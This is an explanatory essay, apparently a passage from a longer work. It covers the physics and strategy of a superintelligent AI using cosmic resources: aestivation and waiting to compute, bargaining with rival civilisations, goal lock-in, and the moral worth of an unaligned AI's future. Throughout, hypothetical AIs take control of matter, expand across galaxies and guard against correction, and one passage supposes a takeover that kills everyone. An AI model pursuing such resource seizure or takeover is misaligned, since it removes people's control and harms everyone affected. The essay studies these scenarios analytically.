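The argument for waiting starts with the cost of erasing information. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin. Setting the bit to 0 leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

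Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the *Landauer limit*. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills all of space, is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). At that temperature the limit is 1.38×10^−23 × 2.7 × 0.693, or 2.6×10^−23 joules per bit.

The cosmic background radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that after about 1.4 trillion years it will be fainter than the radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. The temperature of space will then stay at about 2.67×10^−30 K.

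| Temperature | Least energy to erase one bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 2.9×10^−21 joules | 3.5×10^20 |
| 2.7 K (space today) | 2.6×10^−23 | 3.9×10^22 |
| 10^−8 K | 9.6×10^−32 | 10^31 |
| 2.67×10^−30 K (space in the far future) | 2.6×10^−53 | 3.9×10^52 |

A joule could therefore power about 10^30 times more computing in the distant future. The Earth's mass, turned into energy and used then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations may be *aestivating*, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. They would expand and settle first, then wait to use their energy.

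A computer can use much less energy by working *reversibly*, which means keeping enough information to run every step backwards. It still has to correct errors caused by cosmic rays and worn parts, and each correction means erasing a bit, which uses energy. But it erases bits much less often than an ordinary computer.

An AI that measures delay by its own experience could switch itself off for the wait and wake up a trillion years later as if no time had passed. It would have to leave machines on guard against newcomers and against any part of itself that wanted to start early. Many of these machines would break over such a long time, but Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backups, even very slowly.

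The full gain of 10^30 cannot be achieved in practice, because a working computer heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a machine spread over a sphere 326 million light years across, with about 1.8×10^62 joules to use. This machine would stay colder if it worked more slowly.

| Working temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K (if it started today) | As fast as it likes | Short | 7×10^84 |
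| 7.6×10^−6 K | 5.7×10^21 watts | 10^33 years | 2.5×10^90 |
| About 10^−8 K | 10^10 watts | 5.7×10^44 years | 2×10^93 |
| About 10^−30 K | About 10^−75 watts | About 10^130 years | 2×10^115 |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10^80 for the second row, but their own figures for power and temperature imply about 10^90. In the last row, the machine would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erased bit. If matter lasts only 10^33 years, the second row is the best this machine can do, and waiting still multiplies the amount it can compute by about 350,000, though not by 10^30.

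### The case against waiting

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that an AI could do a great deal of computing now without losing any of this later gain. A computer can put its waste heat into any object the AI controls that is colder than something else, instead of sending it into space.

Suppose the AI has two one-kilogram rocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. The AI can run an engine between them to power bit erasure, with all the waste heat going into the colder rock. When both rocks reach 250 K, the AI has erased about 5×10^25 bits. No energy has left the rocks, so the AI can still keep them for a trillion years and then run an engine between them and a colder sky.

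The AI uses up *negentropy*, the difference between a system's entropy and the most entropy it could have. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature. The present universe has plenty of negentropy because stars are hot, space is cold and most hydrogen hasn't fused.

Waiting starts to help only when everything the AI controls has reached the same temperature. If an object at temperature T_R then gives up its heat to a sky at temperature T, the number of bits the AI can erase is

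N = (C / k ln 2) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the heat needed to warm the object by one degree. For an object at 300 K under a sky at 3 K, the second bracket comes to about 94. Under a sky at 0.003 K it comes to about 100,000, so a patient AI would get over 1,000 times as much from the same object. An AI that used the object straight away and then kept it at the temperature of the sky would gain almost nothing from further cooling.

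Even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the AI could avoid waiting by building a large box, trapping some of today's radiation inside and using the box as another place to put heat. It could repeat this as long as it had matter for more boxes. They conclude that an AI has no reason to wait before it has taken and used up all the matter within reach.

The objection works in principle, but the AI would have to keep its waste heat from leaking away for an extremely long time. Bennett and colleagues say they haven't dealt with the limits of insulation, or with how a realistic model of the expanding universe would change the argument. A machine that radiated its heat into space would lose the later gain, as Sandberg and colleagues assume.

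In both papers, the AI first takes control of matter. Aestivation was meant to explain why expansion might be hard to see. Bennett and colleagues add a reason to expand, because in their model even cold, inert matter is useful for making boxes. They also point out that the same reasoning applies to activities other than computing. For example, an AI that rearranged galaxies as a work of art would lose energy to friction.

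The paperclip maximiser would gain less from waiting, since its main limit is iron, and making more iron releases energy. An AI that needed only a fixed amount of computing might gain the most. Sandberg and colleagues note that it could stay at home and wait until the few resources it had were enough, though it would risk an expanding neighbour arriving first.

### How long could it last?

According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that intelligence could last virtually forever in an expanding universe by using its energy ever more sparingly. He later guessed that a mind that filled the universe would spend its time seeking knowledge, and he thought it would never run out of things to learn. The novelist Olaf Stapledon had instead imagined such a mind as an artist whose works were whole universes.

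Dyson's plan doesn't work if the universe's expansion is accelerating. If the temperature of space never falls below 2.67×10^−30 K, erasing a bit always takes at least 2.6×10^−53 joules, so a finite supply of energy is enough to erase only a finite number of bits. A knowledge-seeking AI would have to stop before it had answered all its questions.

Some theories predict that protons, which are part of every atom, eventually decay. Nobody has seen this happen, and Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 10^34 years. If protons decay, all the paperclips will disappear, along with the machines that made them. This loss wouldn't matter to a maximiser that counted every paperclip ever made, but one that wanted paperclips to exist for as long as possible could do little to prevent it.

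Suppose the gardener wants to give its planet as much light as the Earth gets today. If it fed a star like the sun to a rapidly spinning black hole, the energy would last about 10^22 years. To keep the planet lit for 10^34 years, it would need the mass of around 800 billion suns, more than all the stars in the Milky Way. So even an AI that cared about a single planet could use several galaxies, if it wanted the planet to last as long as matter does.

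Dark energy is the other main uncertainty. If it grows stronger, it could tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a *Big Rip*, and the AI would have to use everything before then. If it fades, more galaxies would stay within reach and space might keep cooling, which would restore some of Dyson's hope. Sandberg and colleagues think waiting would still make sense in most of these cases, because the deadline would probably be far away.

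### What if it meets another civilisation?

The AI might never settle everything it could reach, because other civilisations may be expanding too. In Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilisations, the first meeting would come between 200 million and 2 billion years from now, long before the last probes arrive.

Sandberg and colleagues expect two expanding civilizations that meet to be about equally strong. Both would have had millions of years to reach the limits of technology. At first, each could use only the resources close enough for news of the meeting to have reached them, and both would have roughly the same amount of those. The two civilizations could fight, keep a border or join together.

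AIs that want resources have a reason to avoid war, because fighting would destroy some of what they could otherwise divide. Suppose two AIs dispute a region worth 100 to each, a war would destroy 20 of that, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40 from a war but would get 50 from an equal split. If one side had a 70% chance of winning, it would expect 56 from a war and would refuse an equal split. The weaker side would expect only 24, so both would still do better than fighting if the stronger side took 60 and left 40.

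Bargains like this can fail if each side believes it would probably win, or if neither can trust the other to keep to the border. A defender could make an attack pointless by threatening to destroy whatever it was about to lose, but this wouldn't deter every enemy. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that wants to prevent suffering and meets one that plans to create a lot of it. The first would count the destruction of the second's resources as a success.

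Two AIs with different goals might do better by joining than by dividing the territory. The paperclip maximiser needs iron, and the calculator needs energy. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases about 0.9% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, so the maximiser could take the iron and the calculator the energy. The calculator would get less energy this way than from a black hole, which could convert up to 42% of the same hydrogen's mass. It would agree only if it would lose more in a war.

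The gardener would be content with a border far from its planet. If it can hold that border for about a hundred billion years, the expansion of space will make the border permanent.

### Would the goal last as long as the machines?

In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that human-level AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this *lock-in*. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors want other things. An AI needn't die. It can store enough copies of its goal to correct almost any error, and it can keep an early version of itself to consult when it is unsure what the goal means.

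*Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls its author's earlier case for billion-year lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". SC2_Alexandros thinks such lock-in is almost impossible, arguing that even a drift of 10^−15 a year would add up to a complete change of goals over a trillion years. The arithmetic is wrong, because 10^−15 times 10^12 is only one in a thousand.

If the AI copy in each of 20 billion galaxies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the goal over a trillion years, about 20 million copies would lose it. Most of the others would be too far away for the changed copies to reach, so the distance that stops the AI from correcting a changed copy would also keep that copy from doing much harm. The dangerous period is the first hundred billion years or so, while a changed copy can still send probes to neighbouring galaxies.

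If the calculator waits a trillion years and then computes until 10^32 years from now, its goal has to last 10^20 times longer than the longest period Finnveden and colleagues consider plausible. At a drift of 10^−15 a year, almost no galaxy would still have the goal after 10^17 years.

The paperclip maximiser is much less vulnerable to a later change of goals. It can finish most of its work in the first few billion years, and a change after that would matter only if it led to the paperclips being melted down. The calculator and the gardener depend on their machines keeping the same goals until the very end.

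### Would any of it be worth having?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want many strange things that people would not care about. On this view, the settled universe would be almost worthless, however much happened in it. The things people value, such as friendship, curiosity and fun, came from accidents of human evolution, and an AI trained differently would have no reason to develop them. The AI might not even be conscious, since a machine can pursue a goal without experiencing anything.

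People can hold this view without thinking that only humans matter. They could welcome a future full of conscious machines and friendly aliens, and still expect that an AI nobody had managed to steer would produce neither. They would also count the loss to any alien civilisation that might have made good use of the galaxies the AI took first.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, which considers whether a future shaped by an unaligned AI could be good. Christiano uses "aligned" to mean only that an AI is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI could still build a world that people would admire. He observes that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, but he doesn't think this is true of every AI, and he asks which ones would make good successors.

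*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people are too quick to assume the worst because they picture a paperclip maximiser. An AI trained on human writing might have picked up more human concerns than that. What it would do with the galaxies should also be compared with what people would really do with them, which might not be very admirable.

Suppose people would use 1% of their resources to create happy lives, and an AI would use 2%. If there is a 70% chance that the minds the AI creates are conscious, its future is worth 1.4 times as much as the human one on average by this measure. If the AI would use only 0.01%, its future is worth less than a hundredth as much as the human one. The disagreement is largely about which of these figures is more realistic, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

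A takeover that killed everyone should make us more pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the AI has no experiences or that it wouldn't care about minds it created.

The AI's goal would also affect how many minds there were. The calculator might use its computers to simulate happy people or to calculate digits of pi. The paperclip maximiser doesn't value minds for their own sake, but it might need trillions of intelligent machines to run its mines. If those machines were conscious, the maximiser would have no reason to care whether their lives were good or bad, and if their lives were full of suffering, the universe would be worse than an empty one.
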